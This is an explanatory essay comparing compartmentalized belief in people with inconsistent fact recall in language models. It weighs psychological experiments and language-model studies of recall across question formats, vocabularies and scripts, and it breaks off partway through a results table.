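# Compartmentalized belief in people and language models: what the psychological evidence supports

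## Belief, dissociation and the answers of language models

Compartmentalized belief is the idea that a person holds several separate bodies of information, each used in some situations but not others. Philosophers, who also call this fragmentation, have used it to explain how sensible people contradict themselves without noticing, or fail to use something they know. The rival view is that a person has a single web of belief, in which all their beliefs cohere and together guide thought and action. The same question has recently been raised about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model may get a fact right in one setting and wrong in another.

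The standard human example comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) and concerns his own beliefs about Princeton, where he worked as a philosopher. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. These beliefs contradict each other, because a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south must differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

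Lewis denied that he had ever believed the three things together. He thought his beliefs had split into overlapping fragments. One contained the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two ran parallel. Different fragments came into action in different situations, but never all at once. When the fragments came together, he immediately changed his beliefs and came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

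In *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), the philosopher Andy Egan imagines how this might have looked to an observer. Asked on Nassau Street which way is north, Lewis points across the street. Asked on the train, he points along the tracks. Whenever he wants to get from the street to the tracks or back, he sets off at a right angle. Egan added the pointing, and the rest is one man's memory of his own mistake, so the case is a good illustration but rather weak evidence.

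*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. In one part of the test, the model has to continue the opening of the Wikipedia article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. In another part, it receives only a short question asking which bassist founded Love and Money with the three from Friends Again. Models often succeed with the passage and fail without it. OpenAI's GPT-5, answering without intermediate reasoning, failed on direct questions about roughly 17% of the facts that it could produce when given the passage.

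### What counts as a belief

Whether either case involves a split *belief* depends on what a belief is. In everyday English, "I believe" often signals faith or doubt. Philosophers use "belief" for anything a person takes to be true, even something as ordinary as that there is a coffee mug on the desk.

Many philosophers are functionalists, meaning that they define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, not by what it consists of. Similarly, a hard drive may use magnetic tape or lasers, and it is a hard drive because of the job it does for the computer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the job of a belief into inputs, outputs and an internal role. For example, evidence such as drops on the window leads someone to believe that it is raining. They then use that belief as a premise in reasoning and conclude that the washing on the line is getting wet. The belief also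 guides their actions, so they pick up an umbrella if they want to stay dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) adds that people typically assert what they believe when conditions favour sincerity.

A belief is a stored state that represents something as true and guides both inference and action. A sentence that somebody repeats but never reasons from or acts on does not meet this definition.

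These effects are only typical, though, so the absence of one proves little. Someone who believes that it is raining but likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason not to say so. Speech and action are both fallible evidence of belief, and the hard cases are those where they repeatedly disagree.

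Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that having a belief means behaving in a pattern that an observer can capture by attributing that belief, and does not require a stored item. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs on this view. Functionalists set a stricter standard, but they also leave open whether language models have beliefs, since they define a belief by the role a state plays, whether that state is in neurons or silicon.

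### Single and double dissociations

Psychologists call it a dissociation when two measures that should reflect the same knowledge or ability give different results. The method comes from the study of brain injury, where a patient may lose one ability but keep another that seems closely related. Such a case suggests, but does not prove, that the two abilities depend on separate mechanisms.

Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, use an everyday example to show why this inference is unsafe. Many people can walk normally but can hardly run, even though both activities use the same legs and lungs. Running is more demanding, so lungs at half capacity may be enough for walking but not for running. A single dissociation may therefore show only that one task is harder than the other.

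A double dissociation is a pair of cases with opposite patterns. A broken leg ruins a person's running and spares their throwing, while a broken arm ruins throwing and spares running. Difficulty cannot explain this. If running were merely the more demanding use of the same limbs, then any injury bad enough to stop throwing would stop running as well. (Running and walking pass the same check in reverse: there are presumably no people who can run but not walk.)

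Even a double dissociation can misleadingly suggest separate mechanisms. Chater and Ganis took a simple electronic memory circuit that could either repeat each incoming letter or hold on to one letter and ignore the rest, and they damaged it in every way they could. Five kinds of damage knocked out only the repeating, nine only the holding, and sixteen both. The circuit's main parts take part in both jobs, although these results might suggest that each job has its own part. The philosopher Martin Davies concludes in *Double Dissociation* (2010), rightly, it seems, that a double dissociation supports the hypothesis of separate mechanisms when that is the best available explanation, but does not prove it. Evidence works the same way in the rest of science.

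The Love and Money case is a single dissociation by this standard. The passage gives the model much more help than the short question does, typically about a hundred words of context. Calderon and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which a model could answer all the short questions about a fact without reasoning but could not produce the fact from the passage, in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they attributed these to noise or grading errors. The short question may therefore simply be the harder task.

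People show the same one-way pattern. Egan describes a woman, Lucille, who cannot name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone supplies the name by asking whether it was Gretl.

Lewis's mistake is different. Finding north is no harder from the street than from the train, and in Egan's telling he answers readily in both places. A difference in difficulty can explain why someone fails to answer, but it doesn't explain well why Lewis readily gives two contradictory answers.

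### How a language model comes to answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model works through an enormous body of text, assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. The parameters come to hold facts as a by-product, because a model that has learned who founded the band Love and Money will predict an article about the band a little better. A fact is encoded if it is present in the parameters, whether or not the model can produce it, and the model recalls an encoded fact when it produces that fact in response to a question.

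After this first stage, the model continues text, and it may respond to a question by adding three more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, a further round of training on examples of good answers and on judgements of the model's own attempts. Post-training also changes how the model continues text, and Calderon and colleagues had to allow for this in their test. When a post-trained model has to finish an encyclopedia article, it may write something plausible that never mentions the fact in question. They therefore added a second version of the test, in which a direct question follows the passage, and counted a fact as encoded if the model succeeded on either version.

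When a user asks a question, the model works from its context, which includes the prompt (the question and any instructions that come with it), the conversation so far, and often instructions from the developer that the user never sees. The model uses this context to compute probabilities for the next token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often it selects less likely tokens.

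Language models sample their answers, so the same question can get two different answers with nothing else changed. If a model gives the right name a probability of 60%, about four users in ten will see a wrong one, and any of them who asks only once might conclude that the model lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues put every question to each model eight times and counted it as a success only if more than half of the gradable answers were correct.

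Many current models also write a chain of thought, intermediate text that precedes the final answer. This text becomes part of the context, so it affects everything after it. A model that writes about the band's early days in Glasgow before answering has in effect rebuilt part of the missing article. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that such reasoning helps models recall simple facts that they otherwise practically can't, although a false statement along the way makes a false final answer more likely.

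A language model's parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next, but its context changes. A developer may replace the model with a new version, and products that seem to remember their users generally save notes and add them to the context. So if one version of a model contradicts itself in two separate conversations, the difference must come from the context or from the random sampling of its output.

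An experimenter can ask a model the same question a thousand times, with the model in exactly the same state at the start of each trial. Nobody could have done that with Lewis, who would have remembered the earlier questions and perhaps noticed the problem. Once Lewis did notice his mistake, he stopped making it, but a user who points out a contradiction to a model changes only the context, and the next conversation starts from the same parameters.

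### Three strengths of analogy

When people and models both give inconsistent answers, the similarity between them may be weak or strong. In the weakest case, both simply succeed and fail under matching conditions. Calderon and colleagues compare their results with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person is sure they know a word but cannot produce it. They claim only a functional parallel and do not suggest that models go through human-like mental processes.

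A stronger claim is that people and models organise stored information in the same way, for instance by keeping separate copies of a fact for separate uses. Behaviour alone is weak evidence for this, as the memory circuit shows. With models, researchers can also examine the internal components. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for small sets of components on which a single fact depends in a single question format. In one experiment, on the official languages of countries, switching off such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by between 29% and 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. This is direct evidence about how a model stores facts, but not about how Lewis did, since nobody could run the experiment on him.

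The strongest claim is that the split has the same cause in people and models. Lewis may have had two fragments because he learned the street on foot and the railway from the train. If a model's facts depend on the format of the question, the cause presumably lies in its training text and in the way training adjusts its parameters. Beliefs can be divided in the same way for different reasons. Where the causes differ, a remedy's success in people gives little reason to expect it to work in a model.

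### Four readings of a split

There are four rival readings of cases like these, and each of them has a version for people and a version for models.

- Separate storage: the mind, or the set of parameters, contains distinct bodies of information that a question can reach and new evidence can revise one at a time, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, hold about people.
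- One store, different cues: there is a single body of information, and the wording or the setting of a question determines which part of it comes to mind.
- Assertions that were never beliefs: some of what a person or a model says does not come from a state that guides inference and action, as some philosophers think about religious creeds and certain delusions.
- One belief, reported with noise: a single stable belief lies behind all the answers, and the scatter comes from the way it reaches expression or from the way the test measures it.

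Lewis attributed his mistake to how his beliefs were stored or how he used them, without choosing between separate storage and different cues. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between a mind that has two databases but can open only one at a time and a mind that has one database but can reach only half of it. They admit they have no idea what evidence would distinguish a faulty search from faulty storage.

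## The case that beliefs are stored in separate compartments

Bendaña and Mandelbaum make the most detailed case for separate storage in people. They contrast the view that beliefs form a single web with the view that the mind is fragmented, using five pairs of opposing claims.

| | Single web | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Unity: all beliefs sit in one database. | Isolation: beliefs sit in distinct data structures, each accessible on its own. |
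| Revision | Quineanism (after the philosopher W. V. Quine): revision depends on the whole set of beliefs. | Locality: revision normally takes place within one fragment at a time. |
| Contradiction | Consistency: when one belief changes, all the others adjust to fit. | Inconsistency: a contradiction within a fragment triggers revision, but one between fragments need not. |
| Copies | Uniqueness: the store holds no duplicates. | Redundancy: different fragments may hold copies of the same belief. |
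| Resistance | Conservatism: the more revisions a change would require, the less likely it is. | Multiple resistance: the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change. |

If beliefs form a single web, people who learn something new should drop whatever contradicts it, and an irrelevant change of setting should not affect what they recall. They should also give up almost any other belief before a truth of logic or arithmetic. If beliefs are stored in separate fragments, people should hold many beliefs that contradict each other, and their answers should shift with irrelevant features of the setting. Their most stubborn beliefs should be the ones they identify with, such as the belief that they are good or clever.

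Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't claim that any philosopher has held all five theses of the web, and they suspect that the truth lies between the two extremes. So a result that refutes the web does not by itself show that beliefs are stored in fragments.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also suggest that a new setting opens a new fragment, which stores what a person learns there. For example, someone who learns the word "pusillanimous" in a café will recall it faster after a reminder of the café. They propose that if two fragments that contradict each other become active together, the fragments merge, and the mind deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere. This would explain why Lewis corrected his map of Princeton as soon as he noticed the problem, though they call the idea speculative.

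### Associations that return

The first piece of evidence for separate storage comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In a second room, an experimenter keeps ringing the bell but gives no food, and the dog eventually stops salivating. This process is called extinction. Back in the first room, the dog salivates at the bell again without any retraining. Psychologists call this renewal, and it can happen even after 160 extinction trials.

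People show renewal too. In *Stress enhances the consolidation of extinction memory in a predictive learning task*, participants learned to predict stomach trouble from certain stimuli, then learned in a different context that the trouble no longer followed. They later predicted trouble more often in the original context than in the second one. The effect was large (eta squared, an effect-size measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.48). But according to *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect*, typically only 45–65% of participants show renewal in tasks that don't involve fear.

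Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that returning to the first room reactivates a fragment that extinction never changed. They give the same explanation for why implicit biases tend to return after experimenters have reduced them. But renewal does not require two stored copies. Bustamante, Uengoer and Lachnit (2016), in *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning*, give the more usual account, in which extinction suppresses the original expectation without erasing it, and the suppression works mainly in the context where extinction took place. The two expectations may not even contradict each other, since a dog that expects food after the bell in one room but not in the other is right about both rooms, and a single consistent web of beliefs could include both expectations.

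A variant of the experiment avoids this problem by having participants learn and unlearn the association in the same place, then testing them somewhere new. Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025), in *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, found that students' old expectations returned in the new context, but less so when a stimulus associated with the unlearning was present. But in rats, *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* found that old responses returned when the animals went back to the original context, and did not return in this variant.

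Even the students' result is not explained well by fragments. If each setting has its own fragment, both lessons went into the same one, and the second should have replaced the first. Renewal is well established and shows that learning depends on context, but it is much weaker evidence that the mind keeps duplicates.

### A retracted cause that people still use

Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave participants thirteen messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time. The fifth mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started. The next message retracted this, stating that the room had contained neither. After a ten-minute distraction, participants answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly.

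Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that 90% of those who had read the correction still referred to the paint or the gas. One typical answer was that oil fires are hard to put out. On average, participants drew 4.9 inferences, out of a possible ten, that fitted the retracted story. More than 90% of them recalled the correction when asked, so they hadn't simply missed it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that participants held two contradictory beliefs, and drew on one when asked about causes and the other when asked about the correction.

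Later research supports the basic finding, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the effect as consistent and cites about ten studies. Studies need a comparison group that never saw the false information, because someone who had never read about paint might also guess at chemicals when asked about toxic fumes. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reviews studies that include such a group. Corrections usually reduce people's reliance on the false information, but often not to the level of people who never saw it. The effect seems less dependable outside stories about causes. *Did he or didn't he?* tested whether retracted claims about a fictional man, such as that he had had an affair, still affected people's impressions of him, and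 found mixed evidence in three experiments.

The participants may not have *believed* the retracted cause. The correction removed their only explanation without replacing it, so some may have offered the paint as the best explanation they had left. They also did not have to act on their answers. Bendaña and Mandelbaum assume that using information in sincere inference is enough for belief, but as this report uses the term, a belief also guides action.

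A study by Anderson and Kellam (1992) is harder to explain away because it gave participants a replacement for their first belief. They worked out for themselves how firefighting might be connected with attitudes to risk, then saw data that contradicted their conclusion. They understood and accepted the data, yet they kept using their first conclusion for concrete cases and used the data only for general questions.

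Bendaña and Mandelbaum also rely on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people automatically believe every statement they understand and can reject it only afterwards, if they have the time and attention. If this is right, everyone would constantly pick up contradictory beliefs. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which people who had been warned that some information was false still used it in their reasoning. But a claim can influence people's reasoning without their first believing it, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves call the theory controversial. The warehouse experiment does not depend on the theory, since participants had no reason to doubt the fifth message when they read it.

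### Switched choices, repeated falsehoods and second guesses

In experiments on choice blindness, people choose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly swaps in the other face and asks why they chose it. Most don't notice, and they give reasons for a choice they never made. Hall and colleagues (2012) ran a similar experiment on moral opinions in Sweden. Some people agreed that an action that might harm the innocent can be morally "permissible", then defended the statement after the researchers had secretly changed that word to "forbidden".

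Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this by proposing that these people held both opinions, each controlled by different stimuli. This seems to be their weakest example. A person who trusts the sheet in front of them can make up a justification on the spot, and the experiment doesn't show that they held the second opinion before they saw it on the sheet.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a statement as truer if one has seen it before. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found the effect even for statements that people knew to be false. Participants who read that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots were more inclined to accept the claim later, even if they could name the kilt when asked. After one repetition, participants judged about half of such known falsehoods to be true.

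This dissociation is real and counts against a web of beliefs in which all knowledge is always active, but it doesn't require a second stored belief about saris. Familiar sentences are easier to read, and people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. A participant who relies on that ease may never consult what they know about kilts.

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The second guesses were worse on average, but the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the improvement was larger after three weeks. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the two guesses drew on different fragments, with different sources of error.

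Two noisy readings of one store would produce the benefit of averaging just as well as two fragments, and this explanation is simpler. Suppose that both guesses have the same mean squared error, and that *r* is the correlation between their errors, measured from the true answer. The mean squared error of their average is then (1 + *r*)/2 times that of a single guess. Averaging therefore reduces the error whenever *r* is below 1, and removes a quarter of it if *r* is 0.5. The observed benefit does refute the idea that the first guess is a person's best estimate and the second is the same estimate with noise added.

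### Beliefs about oneself

The prediction about resistance to revision rests on experiments in which people who endured stronger electric shocks to join a group ended up liking it more. Bendaña and Mandelbaum reconstruct this as unconscious reasoning: I went through a lot to join, only an idiot would do that for a group they disliked, and I am not an idiot, so I must like it. The effect disappears in people with low self-esteem, who presumably lack the premise "I am not an idiot."

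Some proponents of separate compartments conclude that beliefs about one's own worth are hard to change because almost every compartment contains a copy. The stubbornness of these beliefs is good evidence against the web of belief account, which predicts that a belief is harder to change when more of a person's other beliefs depend on it. Giving up arithmetic would force far more revisions than admitting to a foolish decision. But nobody has counted the copies, and people may defend beliefs about their own worth simply because they want them to be true.

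### Does the word "fragment" explain anything?

Egan makes a more modest case. He models belief as divided into fragments, which may or may not correspond to separate stores. His example is a friend who was watching television when a thunderstorm cut off the power. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and pressed the switch on the computer, despite knowing that computers need electricity. No single set of beliefs explains both the trip upstairs and the embarrassment that followed.

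Egan argues that allowing the single set to contain contradictions doesn't help. Lewis acted sensibly on one consistent picture of Princeton and then on another, rather than like someone who thought its geometry was impossible. Egan therefore adopts an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which belief is an atlas and people use different maps from it for different purposes.

The setting alone cannot determine which set of beliefs a person uses. Egan describes Ron, who plays expert chess while giving classmates in the same room sincere but terrible advice about their own games. This is a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum's idea that fragments of belief mainly correspond to places.

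Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it should explain. In his example, a man called Magellan, like Lewis, has contradictory beliefs about the streets of his town. Fragmentationists explain why he gives people inconsistent directions by saying that different fragments are active on different occasions. Norby objects that if "active" only means that a fragment's beliefs are guiding what Magellan does, the explanation amounts to saying that he is disposed to act as if something is true when he is disposed to act as if it is true.

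Psychologists could make the theory informative by finding out when people use each belief, but Norby replies that those findings would then provide the whole explanation and fragments would add nothing. He also doubts that fragments match any known division of memory. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of their beliefs about octopuses but not their beliefs about spiders, although both probably belong to the same memory system for animals.

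A fragmentationist could claim only that a person who believes something will act on it in *some* circumstances. Norby points out that people also sometimes act on things they merely go along with. If someone complains that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat, a listener may talk about "the man with the gold tooth" while knowing that the tooth isn't gold.

Egan accepts that a theorist who can divide beliefs as finely as they like can fit fragments to any behaviour, and he sees this as a real danger. One remedy he mentions is to require that fragments correspond to how the mind actually stores information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take this approach.

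Their version can be tested because it holds that a belief can be stored in several copies and that each copy can be revised independently. If several cues reach a single stored item, changing that item should change the answer to every cue. If there are several copies, a correction can change one and leave the others as they were. This goes beyond saying that people behave differently on different occasions, so Norby's charge of triviality does not apply. In practice, though, when an old answer persists after a correction, an experimenter who sees only the answers can't easily tell whether a copy was left unchanged or the correction failed to come to mind.

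One memory experiment comes close to such a test. Hupbach and colleagues (2008) had people learn a list of twenty everyday objects and later a second list. Some were reminded of the first session before learning the second list in the same room. When asked to recall the first list, they wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first when recalling the second. Those who learned the second list in a different room, without a reminder, mixed up the lists much less and about equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the reminder reopened the fragment containing the first list, so the new objects were added to it. The one-way pattern is hard to explain if everything goes into one store that updates as a whole, although Bendaña and Mandelbaum proposed their explanation after the results were known.

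### Identical text in separate vocabularies

Researchers can create the conditions for redundant storage in language models and measure the result, as Howe and Wingate (2026) did in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. A model receives text as a sequence of numbers, one for each token. Howe and Wingate used up to eight copies of a 16,384-token vocabulary, each with its own range of numbers, so "apple" might be token 500 in the first copy and token 16,884 in the second. Each copy encoded an equal share of the same kind of English web text, and nothing in the numbers marked the two tokens as having the same meaning.

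A model that recognised the copies as one language could apply everything it learned from one to all the others. The models mostly failed to do this. With eight copies instead of one, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to predict text equally well. Even at the end of training, models from 1 million to about 1 billion parameters made worse predictions the more copies there were, which suggests that the duplicates were using up limited capacity. When the second vocabulary carried random noise instead of language, it no longer impaired the learning of English, presumably because noise has no structure to learn.

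The same models can share what they learn across copies of a word. When every copy of "apple" started training with the same internal values, the penalty from duplication disappeared, even though the values could diverge during training. Howe and Wingate also took a model trained on one vocabulary and duplicated its entries for each word. The model recovered its original performance in 2% of the original number of training steps. These results show that a shared solution exists but that ordinary training from a random start doesn't reach it.

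Howe and Wingate tried to remedy this by mixing in translations, passages that appeared twice, first in one vocabulary and then in another. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but in most cases they became no better at predicting ordinary text. This is probably because translating only requires converting each token of the first passage into its counterpart. A model can learn to do that as a separate skill and still predict new text in each vocabulary from separately learned information.

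Translations helped with eight copies, but in the model with about a billion parameters they had to make up half of the training data. Directly training a smaller model to represent matching passages alike removed over 80% of the penalty with six or eight copies and none of it with two. The remedies may work better with eight copies because keeping eight wastes more capacity than keeping two, but Howe and Wingate did not identify a cause. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect contradictory fragments in people to merge once both are active, but in these models even copies that agreed usually stayed separate when they appeared side by side.

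In a second experiment, Howe and Wingate used ordinary differences of format. They invented 15,000 people and presented the facts about them either as short biographies or as single questions with answers. A 35-million-parameter model trained only on biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts in a biography. When they trained it on both formats, it completed only 18.8% of them but answered nearly 100% of the questions correctly.

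Surprisingly, giving each format its own vocabulary raised the figure for biographies to 51.5%, although a fact learned in one format was then almost never available in the other. The two formats had been competing for the models' limited capacity, and separating them protected the biographies. These models were tiny and the researchers had chosen enough facts to fill them, so the percentages are weak evidence about commercial systems. Still, Calderon and colleagues found the reverse pattern, in which models could continue an article but not answer the short question. Training can evidently favour either format, so the difficulty of the question is not the whole explanation.

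### Facts that stay in one language

Real languages also have largely separate vocabularies, especially if they use different scripts. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the way models learn facts. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and added each to the training text a set number of times in each of two languages. They then calculated how much seeing a fact once in the other language improved a model's answers, as a percentage of the improvement from seeing it once in the language of the question.

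With perfect sharing, the figure would be 100%. For English and Arabic it was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. To rule out differences of grammar and culture as the cause, Gaber and colleagues repeated the test with two copies of English that had separate vocabularies. The results were –2.6% in the smaller model and –1.5% in the larger, both within measurement noise of zero. The models had developed similar internal structures for the two copies, but no links between matching words.

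This is separate storage in a strong sense, since the model has to learn the same fact twice. Separate vocabularies are only part of the cause. When Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English equivalent but kept the Arabic word order, the figure for the smaller model rose only to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary, it fell to 3.0%, so the shared tokens also have to mean the same thing in both languages.

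A bilingual person also learns unrelated words for the same thing, but presumably connects them by seeing the same dogs and streets while using both languages. A model trained only on text has no such experience to connect them. Even if a person did keep separate knowledge in two languages, the unrelated words would probably not be the reason.

The barrier between languages is lower in large commercial models, but it remains. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, tested models on questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models at the time, answered correctly in both the original language and another language in about 51% of cases. The remaining cases include facts that they also got wrong in the original language. Some facts clearly do transfer between languages. Gemini correctly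 answered a question about the Indian site of Pavagadh in almost every language tested, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

Script seems to matter more than language. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, compared five models that reason before answering. Accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question used the same script as the source of the fact. After they controlled for script, sharing a language made no significant difference. Names are a large part of the problem. When Piratla and colleagues kept names in their original form in translated questions, about two-thirds of the loss disappeared in Gemini 2.0 models.

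Piratla and colleagues doubt that the facts are sealed off. When asked in Hebrew when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, Gemini gave answers scattered around the correct year, 1992. A model that couldn't reach this fact from Hebrew should guess almost any year. When the researchers combined ten answers in each language, the results matched for roughly 90% of the Wikipedia questions. They conclude that most of the gap between languages is noise. But the 90% includes questions that had no gap to explain, so noise may account for a smaller share of the actual failures.

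Other failures to recall a fact depend on the language the model works in. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, told models to consider where a fact came from, choose a language to work in, and translate the answer back. This raised accuracy on facts from other languages by 15 percentage points, compared with 6 for reasoning in the language of the question. The models had encoded many of the facts they missed, and could recall them by working in another language.

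## The case that one store is reached through different cues

Language models can recall some facts only by working in another language. Similarly, someone who can answer a question in one setting but not another may have a single memory that only some cues reach. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished a memory's *availability*, whether the person has stored it, from its *accessibility*, whether they can bring it to mind at the moment. Roediger, Schacter and Craik (2026), in *Endel Tulving*, count these concepts among his main contributions. Availability and accessibility correspond to encoding and recall in a language model.

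### Recalling a word without recognising it

Tulving and Thomson (1973) proposed the principle of encoding specificity, which holds that a cue helps someone remember something only if it matches how they took it in. *Encoding specificity revisited* (2012) describes their experiment. Participants studied words in capitals, each paired with a loosely related cue, such as "WATER" with "whisky". They then saw new words, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that each one brought to mind. These lists included many of the studied words. When participants circled the words they remembered studying, they recognised only 24% of the studied words they had written. They then saw the original cues again and recalled 63% of the studied words.

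A participant could write "water", fail to recognise it, and then recall it on seeing "whisky". Recognising a word is usually easier than recalling it, because the word is on the page, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. The result doesn't require two stores either, because participants had stored water as something to drink, and "lake" made them think of it as something to swim in.

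The effect occurs even when people have learned the words well. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving had sixteen people study 48 word pairs until they had recalled all of them perfectly twice, and they still failed to recognise about 10% of the words. Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, found that even a weakly related cue word greatly improved recall if it had been present when participants studied the target.

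The principle can easily become circular, because a psychologist can always explain a failed cue by saying it didn't match the memory. To make the principle testable, *Encoding specificity revisited* had independent judges rate the word pairs for meaning. Some pairs were similar, such as "lady" and "woman", and others contrasted, such as "man" and "woman". Participants recognised 46–53% of the words when the study cue and the later cue were related to the word in the same way. Recognition fell to 32% when the relation changed from contrasting to similar, as predicted, but stayed at 46% when it changed from similar to contrasting, contrary to the prediction.

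A rival theory explains the same findings with several stored entries. On this view, the mind has one entry for water as a drink and another for water as a place to swim, and studying "whisky–WATER" marks only the first. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, supported this theory with an experiment that involved no studying. He gave 54 students a list of 32 surnames and asked them to circle those of people who were famous before 1950. Later, they saw a first name and a short description of each famous person and had to supply the surname. They had failed to circle 53.4% of the surnames they now recalled. Perhaps "Davis" on its own had reminded them of somebody else. Muter thought that separate entries explained this more simply, but a single memory that "Davis" alone fails to retrieve would produce the same result.

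### Divers, classrooms and video clips

The place where someone learns something can also be a cue. Godden and Baddeley (1975) read lists of words to divers on land or underwater, then tested them four minutes later in either place. The divers remembered far more when tested where they had learned the words. Murre (2021), in *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, estimated the effect at a Cohen's *d* of at least 2.7. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

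Godden and Baddeley's study appears in nearly every textbook on memory, but Murre could find no published replication, so he ran one with sixteen divers, the same number as in the original. The divers did not remember more words in the place where they had learned them, and they recalled words heard underwater better on land. In an addendum to his paper, Murre (2022) corrected the statistics and found that the combination of learning and recall places did affect memory, but not in the way Godden and Baddeley had reported.

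The replication differed from the original in ways that may have weakened the effect. Godden and Baddeley's divers went down about seven metres in cold water off Scotland, over four days. Murre's divers used a heated indoor pool 1.8 metres deep and finished in an hour and a half, while a television crew filmed them. The original result could still be right despite the failed replication, but one small study is weak support for so large an effect.

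Reviews find a real but much smaller effect. *Effects of similarity on environmental context cueing* (Smith, Handy and colleagues, 2014) cites a pooled analysis that found an average *d* of 0.28 across earlier experiments, most of which compared two rooms. It also cites several studies in which students did no worse in exams held outside their usual classroom. *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments* (Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect as hard to reproduce in the laboratory. The study did find it when people learned in a virtual underwater world or on a virtual Mars, especially for items that had seemed relevant to the setting.

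The effect can be very large when each memory has its own setting, whereas a single room shared by a whole list of words is a poor cue for any one of them. In an earlier experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, participants saw each word on top of a different five-second video, such as one of a restaurant or a football match. Showing some of the videos again during the test made participants more than five times as likely to recall the words that went with them (*d* was above 3).

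Experimenters find that returning to the room where people learned something helps them remember it less when more memories share that room. This is what should happen if the room is only a cue. It counts against Bendaña and Mandelbaum's suggestion that a new place opens a new fragment, because if it did, returning to the room should make everything learned there easier to recall, however long the list.

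### Ten questions about one fact

Calderon and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to separate encoding from recall in language models. They gave 13 models ten tasks for each of 2,150 facts. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist in the band Love and Money. Two of its tasks use the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson is named, and four are short questions without the passage. Two of the short questions ask who the bassist was, one in the article's wording and one in everyday English. The other two ask which band Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, again in both wordings. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of the short questions.

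Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if most of a model's answers are right on at least one of the two passage tasks, but as known only if most are right on all four short questions. They always test encoding without a chain of thought, because a model that reasons might work out the answer from other facts. They test knowledge both with and without one. These tests give five profiles, shown here for two of the strongest models tested and for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

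| Profile | What the model does with the Love and Money fact | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Names Paterson from the passage and answers all four questions without reasoning | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Names Paterson from the passage, but needs reasoning to answer all four questions | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
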